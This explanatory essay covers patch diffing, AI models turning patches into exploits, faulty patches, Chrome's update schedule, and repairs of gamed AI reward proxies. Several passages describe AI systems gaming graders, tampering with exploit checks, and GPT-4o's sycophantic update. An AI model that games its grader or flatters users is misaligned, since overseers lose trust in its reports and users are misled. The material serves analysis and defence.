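A patch can show attackers where the flaw was, fail to close it, or break something that used to work. The half-life model of patching leaves out these problems because it assumes that a machine is safe from a flaw as soon as it has the patch, and that the patch changes nothing else. The first problem is a reason to install patches quickly, but the other two are reasons to test them before installing.

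### How a patch gives the flaw away

Patch diffing means comparing software before and after a patch to find the flaw that the patch removed. Attackers who do this don't have to search the whole program, because the changed code is usually close to the mistake. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports Google's explanation that attackers find AI more useful for n-days than for zero-days because the model has much less to read. Patch diffing is easiest when the source code is public. With closed software such as Windows, attackers have to work from the compiled program, which lacks most of the names and structure that help people understand code.

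David Brumley and colleagues automated part of this work long before language models could write code. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), they looked for checks that patches had added to five Microsoft programs, then computed inputs that the old version of the program would accept and the new one would reject. This produced an exploit for each program within minutes. Some of the exploits only crashed the program or leaked information, and the method works only when the patch adds a missing check. The researchers still warned that staggered updates could let the first people to receive a patch attack those waiting for it.

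Most real attacks came much later than that. In the sample from Mandiant's 2020 analysis, 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites that analysis and also gives the example of WannaCry, a worm that locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used. WannaCry is a poor example of how long patch diffing takes, because its makers didn't need to study the patch. They used an exploit that the NSA had developed and the Shadow Brokers had leaked four weeks before the attack.

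### Anthropic's test on Firefox and Windows

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well the company's models could turn recent patches into exploits. They switched off the safeguards that normally make the public models refuse such requests. Each model had three attempts at each flaw and no internet access.

The first test used 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from websites. A model had to crash the unpatched version but not the patched one, which showed that it had found the flaw the patch fixed. It then had to turn the crash into a working exploit, which the testers confirmed by checking that the exploit could read a secret from a file that should have been inaccessible.

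The second test, done without source code, used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Here an exploit counted as working only if it gave a user with few privileges full control of the machine.

| | Firefox (18 flaws) | Windows (21 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that Opus 4.8 used to cause a crash | 11 | 15 |
| Flaws that Mythos Preview used to cause a crash | 14 | 18 |
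| Working exploits by Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Working exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
| Mythos Preview's fastest crash | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |

Mythos Preview's first working Firefox exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Models also improved quickly. Opus 4.5, the weakest at the Firefox task, produced a crash for only two of the 18 flaws.

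The testers took the fastest successful attempt for each flaw and then sorted the flaws by that time. The 12-hour figure therefore seems to apply only if someone works on all the flaws at once. An attacker who tried them one after another would need longer, though renting more computing power is easier than hiring more experts.

The exploits are also only part of an attack. The Firefox test ran the JavaScript engine by itself, and attacking the whole browser would normally require another flaw to escape its sandbox. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run code on the machine. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. They didn't time human experts on the same flaws, so the study doesn't measure how many times faster the models are than people.

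Those limits are little help to defenders who relied on slow exploit development. The Firefox fixes were visible in Mozilla's public source code for a median of 19 days before the release that contained them, so attackers could study a fix before ordinary users had an update to install. For Windows, Xiao and colleagues use the schedule of Autopatch, Microsoft's managed update service, which takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a customer's devices and forces a restart only on day 11.

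The results also make it harder to decide which patches can wait. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 Windows flaws, and Mythos Preview caused a crash with 13 of them. A crash isn't an exploit, but the model also gained full control using at least one flaw rated "unlikely". It failed to build a working exploit for 13 of the 21 flaws, but defenders could not have reliably predicted which ones.

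### From demonstrations to attacks

Miggo, a company that sells protection for running applications, ran a similar test on the day of a real release. On 20 May 2026, Drupal patched a critical flaw in its website-building software. Miggo had set Claude to watch for the update while its researchers went to dinner. Claude found the relevant change, set up an unpatched copy of Drupal and had a working exploit 51 minutes after detecting the patch, for less than $10. Five attempts failed before that, and a researcher had to give Claude "some nudging" when it got stuck on the syntax.

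Drupal was a favourable target because its source code is public and its maintainers had announced the four-hour release window more than two days earlier. The Drop Times' *Drupal Security Advisories Highlight Need for AI Code Governance* also points out that Miggo attacked only its own copy. Other people published exploit code the next morning. Drupal reported attempts against real sites early on 22 May, about a day and a half after Miggo had its exploit. The test shows what an attacker could have done that evening, but real attackers seem to have taken longer.

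The announcement was useful to defenders too, although it omitted the details they needed to determine whether they were at risk. Before the release, a California state advisory, Cal OES's *CSIC Cyber Advisory Upcoming Highly Critical Drupal Release*, warned that the flaw affected almost all modern Drupal sites. It turned out to affect only sites that used the PostgreSQL database, which Drupal estimated at under 5% of installations, according to Security Affairs' *CVE-2026-9082*. Because the details were secret until the patch came out, many site owners prepared for a flaw that didn't affect their sites.

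In one observed attack of this kind, the PaperCut campaign, an attacker's AI agents compared the software before and after the patch. Xakep's *Хакер использовал сотни ИИ-агентов для атак на PaperCut* (2026) reports that other attackers had already used the two flaws as zero-days. The patch therefore probably helped a newcomer join attacks already under way. A person still set the campaign's goals and limits, according to Clubic's *Assisté par des centaines d'agents IA*.

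In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a more automated system, a framework called exploit_agent that connected several AI models. Google's researchers found it on an attacker's server that had been left open to the internet, along with data stolen from victims. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the framework compared the code of popular web applications before and after patches, looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it.

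*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's analysts believe no human was involved at any stage of the intrusion. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* is more cautious, because Google didn't demonstrate that every exploit worked or that every stage of each intrusion was autonomous. The stolen data alone can't show whether the attack was fully automated, since the server also held ordinary password-guessing tools. But Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the Google report, told Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that the attacker had used AI to find flaws, write exploits and gain unauthorised access to organisations. Her account makes this an observed attack, though how often the automated part succeeded remains unclear.

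Many AI-written exploits don't work. After the PHP2Shell patch, hundreds of exploits appeared online, most of them useless and probably written by AI, and defenders had to check them. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. Patch diffing can't directly explain that rise, because attackers used those flaws before a patch existed. It might contribute indirectly, since a patch for one flaw can lead attackers to a similar one that the vendor missed.

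### Patches that don't close the flaw

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (2011), Zuoning Yin and colleagues sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. Depending on the system, 14.8% to 24.4% of the fixes were wrong in ways that affected users. The rate was 39% for concurrency bugs, which appear only when several parts of a program run in an unlucky order. Unfamiliarity with the code seems to have contributed, since 27% of the faulty fixes came from developers who had never worked on the files they were changing.

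Most of those bugs had nothing to do with security. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (2017), by Frank Li and Vern Paxson, examined more than 4,000 security fixes for over 3,000 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. About 7% of the fixes failed to close the flaw completely, and nearly 5% harmed the software. Security fixes tend to be smaller than other bug fixes, which may partly explain why these rates are lower than Yin's. Both studies could count only failures that somebody noticed, so the true rates are probably higher.

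Even a 7% failure rate adds up. The median organisation in Verizon's data had 16 known exploited flaws to patch in 2025. If each patch independently had a 7% chance of being incomplete, there would be a 69% chance that at least one of the 16 left a way in. (Patches for famous flaws may be better than average because more people check them, or worse because vendors write them in a hurry.)

Microsoft's SharePoint patch of July 2025 shows how an incomplete fix can combine with patch diffing. A researcher had demonstrated the attack at the Pwn2Own contest in May, and Microsoft released patches on 8 July. Within about ten days, attackers were breaking into servers with variants of the attack that bypassed those patches. Microsoft then issued emergency updates, which it described as more robust. Even customers who had installed the first patch within an hour were exposed to the variants. Some attackers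 had stolen cryptographic keys that let them return after the second patch unless administrators replaced the keys.

In such a case, the correction lag should run until a fix that works is in place. Ending it at the first patch would make Microsoft's customers look safe on the day they installed that patch, even though the mass attacks came later.

AI can write both exploits and patches. In August 2025, at the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and patched 43 of them. But passing a contest's checks doesn't guarantee that a patch is right. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), Wang, Pradel and Liu re-examined AI-written fixes that had passed a popular programming benchmark. They found that 7.8% of these failed the project's own full set of tests,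 which the benchmark hadn't run. Nearly 30% behaved differently from the human developer's fix, which doesn't necessarily mean they were wrong.

Those were mostly ordinary bugs, and today's models are much stronger than the 2025 systems in both exercises. The 7.8% isn't comparable to Li and Paxson's 7%, which measures something else. But the result illustrates a problem that better models won't automatically remove. If a developer accepts any patch that passes the tests, the tests become a proxy for a correct patch, and a model can learn to pass them without fixing the flaw.

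### CrowdStrike's faulty update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released an update to help its Falcon software recognise a new attack technique. Falcon runs deep inside Windows, so when the update made it fail, the whole computer crashed, and often crashed again on restarting. Microsoft estimated that the failure affected 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed procedures.

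The new file relied on 21 input values, but Falcon supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's automated checker should have caught the mismatch, but it had a bug and approved the file. Earlier files of the same type had worked, which made the company overconfident.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which is very fast for a patch. But a computer that keeps crashing can't reliably download a correction, so staff had to repair many machines by hand. Roughly 99% of the company's Windows sensors were back online after about ten days, so nearly all of the delay came after CrowdStrike had corrected its mistake.

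The update shows how much damage a rushed defensive change can do when it reaches everyone at once. It isn't evidence of how often security patches fail, because it didn't patch a vulnerability in Falcon. Customers could choose to stay on an older version of Falcon itself, but that setting didn't delay this kind of update. Simultaneous failures are worse than the same number spread over a year, because the people who could repair one machine are busy with thousands of others.

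### How long to test a patch

Suppose a company can install a patch today or test it for d days first. Testing lowers the chance of installing a bad patch, but it also gives attackers more time. Let b be the chance that the patch is bad, B the cost of installing a bad one, and s the number of days of testing needed to halve that chance. Attacks begin T days after the patch and then cost the company an expected c dollars for each further day it waits. The expected loss from waiting d days is

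L(d) = bB × 2^(−d/s) + c × max(0, d − T).

There is no reason to install before day T, because until then testing reduces the first term and adds nothing to the second. After that, the company should keep testing only while another day removes more expected loss than it adds. The best delay is therefore T or

s × log₂(bB ln 2/(cs)),

whichever is later. If the second number is negative and attacks start at once, the company should install immediately.

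The table uses a 5% chance of a bad patch, which is close to Li and Paxson's rate for harmful fixes. The other figures are invented. A bad patch costs $100,000, and three days of testing halve the chance of releasing one. Once attacks begin, the company has a 0.05% chance each day of a $1 million break-in, so c is $500 a day.

| When attacks begin | Best delay | Expected loss at best delay | Expected loss if it waits 30 days |
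|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days after the patch | 30 days | about $5 | about $5 |
| 5 days after the patch | 5 days | $1,570 | $12,500 |
| On the day of the patch | 3.6 days | $3,980 | $15,000 |
| On the day of the patch, with four times the daily risk | 0 days | $5,000 | $60,000 |

A 30-day testing period goes from nearly free to very expensive when attacks start early. Faster exploitation also raises the loss for a company that chooses its delay perfectly, from $5 to almost $4,000, because the company has to accept more risk from bad patches. Some testing can still be worthwhile even when attacks begin on day zero, because in this case the first day of testing removes about $1,000 of expected loss from a bad patch and adds only $500 from attacks.

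Steve Beattie and colleagues studied the same trade-off in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (2002), using records of real patches and attacks. They recommended installing patches 10 or 30 days after release. That advice might have been sensible then, but either delay would often be far too long for an exposed server today.

Mandiant's average time-to-exploit is −7 days, meaning that attacks begin, on average, a week before the patch is released. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites this figure as a reason security teams are turning to AI to find and fix flaws. But it doesn't shorten the best delay before installing a patch any more than a figure of zero would, because installing the patch can't prevent attacks that have already happened.

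The best delay depends just as much on how much damage a bad patch would do. If a bad patch would cost a factory $1 million by stopping production, the best delay with attacks from day zero rises from 3.6 days to almost 14. Eurasia Review takes this objection to urgent patching seriously, and recommends that operators agree in advance on temporary restrictions, such as cutting off remote access, which would lower c while testing continues.

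Faster testing helps even more directly. If halving the risk took 12 hours of testing instead of three days, the best delay in the third row would fall to 1.9 days and the expected loss to about $1,300. Drupal also saved time by urging site owners, in an advance notice (Drupal, 2026), to install the latest ordinary update before 20 May, so they could deal with unrelated upgrade problems before the security patch arrived.

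The model leaves out very large failures like CrowdStrike's, which an average cost of $100,000 would hide. It also assumes that each company learns only from its own tests, but many companies wait to see whether a patch breaks other people's machines. Waiting works only if somebody else installs the patch first, which vendors can arrange by releasing an update in stages.

### The three costs in proxy repair

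Of these risks, revealing the flaw is probably the smallest for AI proxies. After a patch, a model being trained with reinforcement learning normally just receives different scores, and doesn't compare the old grader with the new one to find out what was fixed. But an agent that can read the grading code might learn from a change to it, and a detailed published account of a reward hack could end up in the training data of later models. Developers can avoid most of this by keeping graders private, although outside researchers would then have a harder time checking the repair.

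Incomplete repairs seem much more likely. Suppose a grader overrates answers that contain the phrase "studies show", and the overseers subtract points for it. The model may start writing "research confirms" instead, because the grader still rewards claims of evidence without checking them. Overseers can rescore old outputs to see whether the repair catches the known trick, but only further training against the new grader will reveal the phrase that replaces it.

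Xiao and colleagues had to guard against a similar problem in their experiment. Their basic test for a Windows exploit was whether a standard command showed that the user had full control. A model could have passed by replacing that command or tampering with the grader. They therefore rebuilt each exploit, ran it on a fresh machine, and had another AI model check for cheating. They also used a random code in each run so that a model couldn't print the expected answer in advance. Each of these defences blocks more than one specific trick, but the check for cheating relies on a model that could make mistakes.

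Correcting a grader can also create a new loophole. Suppose a grader's score is the true quality of an answer plus one point for every 100 words. Overseers notice that the model pads its answers, so they subtract two points for every 100 words, not realising that one would be enough.

| Answer | Length | True quality | Old score | Score after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 400 words | 8 | 12 | 4 |
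| Padded | 1,000 words | 6 | 16 | −4 |
| Too short | 50 words | 5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The patch moves the padded answer from first place to last, but the new grader ranks the short answer above the complete one. Training against this grader would teach the model to leave out things the user needs. In this example the new hack is worse than the old one, since true quality falls from 6 to 5. A test set containing only padded answers would miss this, much as CrowdStrike's checker missed a fault that earlier files hadn't exposed.

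If overseers find the flaw during training, they can test a new grader more safely than a company can test a patch, because they can pause the run. The pause costs money because expensive computers may sit idle, and competitors may keep going. In the delay formula, c is then the daily cost of the pause instead of the expected loss from attacks. If the flawed model is already in use, its users remain exposed during testing, and the developer faces a similar choice to a company with an unpatched server. Restricting what the model can do, or going back to an earlier version, would give the overseers more time to check that the new grader doesn't allow a new hack.

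## Automatic updates and faster release cycles

Most users of Google's Chrome browser never decide when to install a patch, unlike companies that test each one first. Since 2008, Chrome has downloaded updates in the background and switched to the new version at the next restart, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). These automatic updates are the strongest evidence that defenders can patch faster, because they remove most of the human triage and approvals that Abbasi blames for slow patching.

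### What silent updates changed

Thomas Duebendorfer and Stefan Frei measured the effect in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security* (2009). Browsers send their version number to the websites they visit, so they could tell from Google's server logs which versions people were running each day. Three weeks after a new release, 97% of active Chrome users had it, compared with 85% for Firefox, 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera, whose users had to reinstall the whole program to update. Under the half-life model, those figures imply half-lives of about 4 days for Chrome and 53 days for Opera.

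Chrome's lead over Firefox is weak evidence about update methods, because Duebendorfer worked for Google and people who had already switched to a new browser in 2009 may have been unusually keen on new software. But the gap between Chrome and Opera is so large that the update method probably explains most of it.

Recent figures of this kind are hard to find. Google usually announces that an update will reach users over the coming days and weeks, without giving percentages. Updates can take longer to reach phones than computers. heise online's *Update now! Chrome security vulnerability is being attacked* reports that Android's app store doesn't offer new Chrome versions to all phones at once, and that some users wait hours or days. heise online's *Chrome update patches a critical vulnerability* warned that another update could take several days to weeks to reach some devices.

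An anonymous researcher reported a Chrome flaw to Google on Friday 6 November 2026, and Google released a patch three days later, according to International Business Times' *Google Patches Eighth Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026). Attackers were already using the flaw. CISA gave federal agencies until 24 November to install the patch, so an agency that met the deadline could still have been exposed for 15 days after the patch's release, five times as long as Google took to produce it.

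### From six weeks to two

Chrome's source code is mostly public, so a fix is often visible before users can install it. Google calls this delay between a fix's publication and its release the patch gap, which doesn't include the time users then take to install the update. In 2019 the security firm Exodus Intelligence pointed out two cases where attackers could have exploited the gap, according to TechRadar's *Google will get faster at releasing Chrome security patches*. Google responded by releasing security updates every two weeks, between its main versions.

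| From | New version | Planned security updates | Median delay from public fix to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Every 6 weeks | No fixed schedule | 33 days (Chrome 76, 2019) |
| Late 2019 | Every 6 weeks | Every 2 weeks | 15 days (Chrome 78) |
| 2021 | Every 4 weeks | Every 2 weeks | – |
| 2023 | Every 4 weeks | Weekly | – |
| September 2026 | Every 2 weeks | Weekly | – |

The dates come mainly from Mason and Ravichandran's *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* (2026) and their follow-up, *Fresher features, faster fixes* (2026). Google doesn't seem to have published a measured delay for any stage after 2019, so the later improvements have to be estimated.

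News reports have muddled the older figures. TweakTown's *Google gets serious about making its Chrome browser more secure* gives an average of 35 days before Chrome 77, which is close to the median of 33. It calls weekly updates a fivefold increase in pace, but this compares how long a fix waited (35 days) with the time between updates (seven days). A fix that is ready at a random moment waits an average of 3.5 days for the next weekly release, which is 3.5 days less than under the two-week schedule that weekly updates replaced. BetaNews' *Google is switching to weekly Chrome updates to boost security* (2023) describes the 35 days as the delay between discovering a flaw and patching it, which would be a third interval.

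The move from a four-week to a two-week release cycle helps less severe fixes, which wait for the next main version of Chrome. Google copies severe fixes straight into the version people are already using. For each main version, Google sets aside a copy of the code, called a branch, and tests it before release. For Chrome 153, the time from branch to release would have been 29 days under the old timetable (24 August to 22 September) and was 22 days under the new one (17 August to 8 September). A fix also has to wait for the next branch, which takes 14 days on average in a four-week cycle and 7 in a two-week cycle. The average total wait therefore fell from about 43 days to 29. Google doubled the number of versions but cut the wait by only a third, because the time from branch to release fell by only about a quarter.

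Many fixes may take that slow route. Chrome 155 fixed 247 flaws, 190 of which Google rated medium or low severity, according to ETV Bharat's *Chrome 155 Update Fixes 247 Security Flaws, Including 4 Critical Bugs* (2026). Those ratings may well be right, but Xiao and colleagues showed that Mythos Preview could exploit at least one Windows flaw that Microsoft had rated as unlikely to be exploited. An attacker with 29 days to study a public fix has plenty of time to find out whether a flaw rated medium is more useful than its rating suggests.

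### The twice-weekly trial

On 30 July 2026, Google announced that it was testing two Chrome security updates a week because attackers with AI could exploit public fixes faster. It hadn't yet decided whether to make the schedule permanent, according to TechRepublic's *Google Tests Twice-Weekly Chrome Security Updates as AI Finds More Vulnerabilities* (2026). Mason and Ravichandran didn't mention the trial when they announced the two-week cycle in September, and Google doesn't appear to have published a result since.

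It is unclear from the release record whether Google updates Chrome on a regular twice-weekly schedule. Google's *Chrome Releases* (2026), the official log, lists one update to the main desktop version between 3 and 6 November, and two for Android. The patch for the exploited flaw followed on 9 November. Sada El-Balad's *جوجل تطلق تحديثاً أمنياً طارئاً لمتصفح "كروم 156" لسد 21 ثغرة أمنية* describes an update to Chrome 156 as the third batch of fixes in one week. Google is clearly willing to release more than one update a week, but these dates don't look like a regular schedule, and emergency patches would produce a similar pattern.

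### Waiting for the restart

Even if the trial becomes permanent, it can save the average fix only another 1.75 days. A larger delay may come after the patch reaches the user's computer. The update of 1 December fixed 229 flaws, 21 of them critical, but PCQuest's *Chrome patches 229 security flaws* (2026) reminds readers who keep dozens of tabs open for weeks that a downloaded patch doesn't take effect until they restart the browser.

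Google says that waiting for users to restart can add significantly to the risk of attack, but it doesn't say how long users take. The table below uses assumed averages of two days for an update to reach a computer and four more for the user to restart.

| Security updates | Wait for release | Wait for download | Wait for restart | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every two weeks | 7 days | 2 days | 4 days | 13 days |
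| Weekly | 3.5 days | 2 days | 4 days | 9.5 days |
| Twice a week | 1.75 days | 2 days | 4 days | 7.75 days |
| Twice a week, no restart | 1.75 days | 2 days | 0 days | 3.75 days |

Each doubling of the release rate saves half as much time as the one before. On these assumptions, removing the restart would save more than twice as much time as moving from weekly to twice-weekly updates.

Google is developing "dynamic patching" for this reason. It would replace Chrome's many separate processes with updated versions, one at a time, while the browser stays open. Google hasn't given a date for it. A smaller change has already arrived on Macs, where Chrome often keeps running after the user closes its last window. Since Chrome 150, it restarts itself if no windows are open and an update is waiting.

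Google also says that triage, fixing, testing and release take one to two days. With weekly releases, the usual total must be longer, because a finished fix waits 3.5 days on average for the next release. Google's figure probably describes urgent fixes or leaves out that wait.

The work before release has become faster too. People used to spend 5 to 30 minutes or more assessing each security report, which became a problem in March 2026, when Google received more reports than in all of 2025. Software now filters out spam and duplicates, tries to reproduce the bug and sends it to the right engineer. The AI systems that draft patches also criticise them and write tests. Google estimates that automated triage saves hundreds of hours a month, though it admits this is hard to measure.

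Chrome also depends on other people's patches. About 1,700 outside components reach its users in some form, and when a component's developers fix a flaw, Chrome's users aren't safe until Chrome adopts the new version. The Chromium Projects' *Quarterly Updates* (2026) asks the engineers responsible for each component to adopt a managed update process this year, automated where possible. In these cases Google is the one slow to install patches, and it is responding as it did when its users were slow, by automating updates.

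### Did speed make browsers safer?

*Moving Targets* (Sandy Clark and colleagues, 2014) found that Firefox's switch to six-week releases in 2011 did not lead to a higher rate of vulnerabilities, even though faster releases leave less time to check new code. The study compared the rapid releases with an extended version that Mozilla kept for organisations, which received security fixes without the new features. This avoids many of the differences that would confuse a comparison between Firefox and another browser. The paper suggests that frequent changes may even help defenders, since attackers need time to learn how new code works.

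That result is stronger evidence against the worry about rushed code than it is evidence that speed helps. The study counted reported flaws, and people had had less time to find them in newer code. It also didn't measure how many users attackers had compromised. An attacker with an AI model that can read a large program in hours may not need much time to learn new code, so any advantage for defenders could be smaller now than in 2014.

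When browsers fell below 10% of Google's zero-day count in 2025, Charrier and colleagues credited hardening, and perhaps better concealment by attackers, but not faster updates. That makes sense, because faster updates can't prevent a zero-day's first use. They mainly prevent n-day attacks, which the count excludes.

Faster updates could still indirectly raise or lower the number of zero-days. If a browser exploit stops working on most computers a few days after someone detects it, it is worth less, and fewer people may develop one. But if old exploits stop working, attackers who used to rely on them may buy zero-days instead.

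Hardening explains more of what researchers saw. A browser's sandbox confines a web page's code so that an attacker who takes over the page can't reach the rest of the computer. Every 2025 sandbox escape that Charrier and colleagues analysed relied on a component of the operating system or the hardware, whereas earlier escapes, such as two from 2023, had worked against the browser's sandbox in general. Chrome's developers also made its code safer. According to The Chromium Projects, the share of its main C++ code protected by checks against a common memory error rose from 65% to 78% during 2025, and developers replaced the code that reads PNG images with a version in Rust.

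This shift also complicates the count. If an attack starts in Chrome and escapes through a flaw in Android, the Android flaw is counted as an operating-system zero-day. Operating-system zero-days rose from 31 in 2024 to 39 in 2025. Some of the fall in the browser share may therefore come from attackers relying more on operating-system flaws in browser attacks, in addition to any real decline.

The number of exploited zero-days patched in Chrome each year hasn't fallen since releases sped up. Google patched eight in 2025 and had already patched eight in 2026 by 9 November. In one campaign in September, four espionage groups used the same exploit kit, BlueMoon, to combine Chrome and Windows zero-days. These figures count against any claim that faster updates have solved the zero-day problem, but they aren't good evidence that Chrome has become less safe, because more people are looking for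 attacks now.

A better test would be to count successful attacks on Chrome users after each patch. Google already releases updates in stages. If it chose at random who gets an update first, it could compare successful attacks among early and late recipients. The difference would show how much getting a patch a few days earlier protects users, provided Google could detect enough of the attacks.

### Where automatic updates stop

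Microsoft Edge, Opera and Vivaldi are built on Chromium, the code underlying Chrome, and inherit many of its flaws. After Google fixed 37 flaws in October 2026, Microsoft confirmed on the 13th that it was working on its own update, according to Chip.pl's *Chrome dostaje łatkę na 37 luk bezpieczeństwa. A co z użytkownikami Edge?* (2026). The makers of these browsers must check that Google's changes don't break their own features. Until they finish, even browsers that update automatically have no update to download, and attackers can already read Google's fixes.

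Companies often wait before installing updates. Suppose a company tests every Chrome update for five days. With weekly releases, each test ends before the next update arrives. With two releases a week, a new update arrives about every 3.5 days, before the previous one has been fully tested. To keep up, the company would have to run tests in parallel or shorten them.

Google offers companies a compromise called Extended Stable, which brings new features only every eight weeks. Clubic's *Google corrige en urgence une faille zero-day dans Chrome* reports that this version also got the patch for the flaw exploited in November. A company can therefore delay new features and still get an urgent fix. Google still recommends the two-week version for most business users, calling it the most secure option. Administrators can also set Chrome to remind staff to restart it and eventually force a restart.

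Fixes for phones depend on more firms, since a fix for a graphics chip may have to pass from the chip designer to Google, then to the phone's manufacturer and sometimes to a mobile network. In *Mind the Gap* (2022), Google's Project Zero reported that over the summer the chip designer Arm had fixed several graphics driver flaws that Project Zero had found, but every test phone with the affected chips was still vulnerable in November. Updating Chrome doesn't replace such drivers. Attackers have used a flaw in Qualcomm's graphics library to run code inside Chrome on Android, although Google can sometimes change the browser to block access to such a flaw.

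Automatic updates help less with network equipment, even though attackers value it more. Restarting a firewall can cut off a whole office, so its owner may be reluctant to let the manufacturer choose the time. Factories have the same problem with the computers that control their machines. A hospital may also have to wait for a scanner's manufacturer to check that an update doesn't interfere with the scanner. A faulty patch would seriously disrupt work at any of these places, and automatic updates could send one to every device at once, as happened with CrowdStrike.

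Charrier and colleagues found that many flaws in security and networking products came from missing input checks and incomplete authorisation, which manufacturers know how to prevent. For equipment that owners can't restart every week, preventing such flaws before sale would probably help more than a faster release schedule.

### One change for everyone

Updating is most fully automatic for software that runs on the provider's own servers. When Google fixes a flaw in the part of Gmail that runs in its data centres, users don't have to download anything or restart. Providers may still introduce a change gradually in case it causes problems, but they control every machine that needs it. If the code is private, attackers also can't compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

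Such fixes rarely appear in the statistics, because customers don't need to act and providers have therefore had little reason to publish a CVE record. Microsoft began publishing CVE records for critical flaws in its cloud services only in 2024. The patching data therefore mostly describe software that someone other than the provider has to update, and they probably make defenders look slower overall than they are. But the data also omit any server flaws that providers were slow to fix or never noticed, so the missing cases may not all be successes.

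An AI developer that runs its models on its own servers can, much like Gmail's operators, replace a model for everyone within hours or go back to an earlier one. Business customers may ask to stay on a particular version because their products depend on its behaviour, an arrangement closer to Chrome's Extended Stable channel. But a small security fix can usually go into an old version of Chrome without changing much else, while retraining a model may alter the behaviour those customers wanted to keep. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer has even less control than a router manufacturer, because it may not know who has a copy.

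Automatic delivery doesn't help anyone notice a flaw or find the right repair. Attackers were using Chrome's November flaw before anybody reported it to Google, and no update schedule could have shortened that period. The repair can also be wrong. In an earlier emergency, Google's first update left one of two exploited flaws open, contrary to the company's announcement, according to heise online.

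Suppose overseers take 60 days to notice that a model is gaming its grader, and another 20 to correct the grader, retrain the model and test it. If users then take 43 days to install the new model, the correction lag is 123 days. Running the model on the developer's own servers might cut the last step to one day and the total to 81. Cutting that step to an hour would save less than another day, so to get much below 81 days, the developer would have to notice the gaming sooner or retrain faster.

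## How long it has taken to repair AI proxies

In April 2025 OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within five days. Few other AI cases have such clear dates, because developers rarely publish both when a model began gaming its proxy and when the fix took effect.

### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

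OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to the mix of reward signals in training. OpenAI rates answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

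Each change had looked beneficial by itself. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the reward for an answer is

(1 − w) × quality + w × approval,

where w is the weight on users' approval. An honest answer has quality 8 and approval 5, and a flattering one has quality 5 and approval 9.

| Weight on approval (w) | Reward for the honest answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
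| 0.3 | 7.1 | 6.2 |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 |

Suppose w starts at 0.3 and two changes each add 0.1. The honest answer still wins after either change alone, but the flattering answer wins after both.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured it. The company also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the sycophancy, so it was a poor check on the new reward. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

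The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by 29 April and that paying users were due to get it later that day. OpenAI took about three days to notice the problem and another two to reverse it.

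In those five days OpenAI withdrew a model, which is easier than repairing a reward. The company already had an acceptable earlier version and could switch back to it on its own servers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company will revise how it collects and uses feedback, with more weight on long-term satisfaction, but gives no date for the new reward. The five days also start at release, but flattering answers must have begun to earn high rewards earlier, during training.

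Going back to an old version is harder once a flaw has spread to later models. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes a reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. The reward model scored answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models trained with it mentioned them more often. OpenAI then used some of those models' outputs to train new models, which also began mentioning the creatures more often. Correcting the reward model would not have removed these mentions from the outputs it had already influenced.

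### Coding benchmarks and their replacements

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI developers used for about 18 months to compare their models. It is an evaluation proxy, not a training reward, so a flaw in it misleads the people who read the scores but doesn't by itself change how a model behaves.

SWE-bench Verified was itself a repair of an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench. Released in 2023, SWE-bench gave models real bug reports from public software projects and ran each project's tests on their fixes. Some of those tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, kept 500 that seemed sound, and published them that August as SWE-bench Verified.

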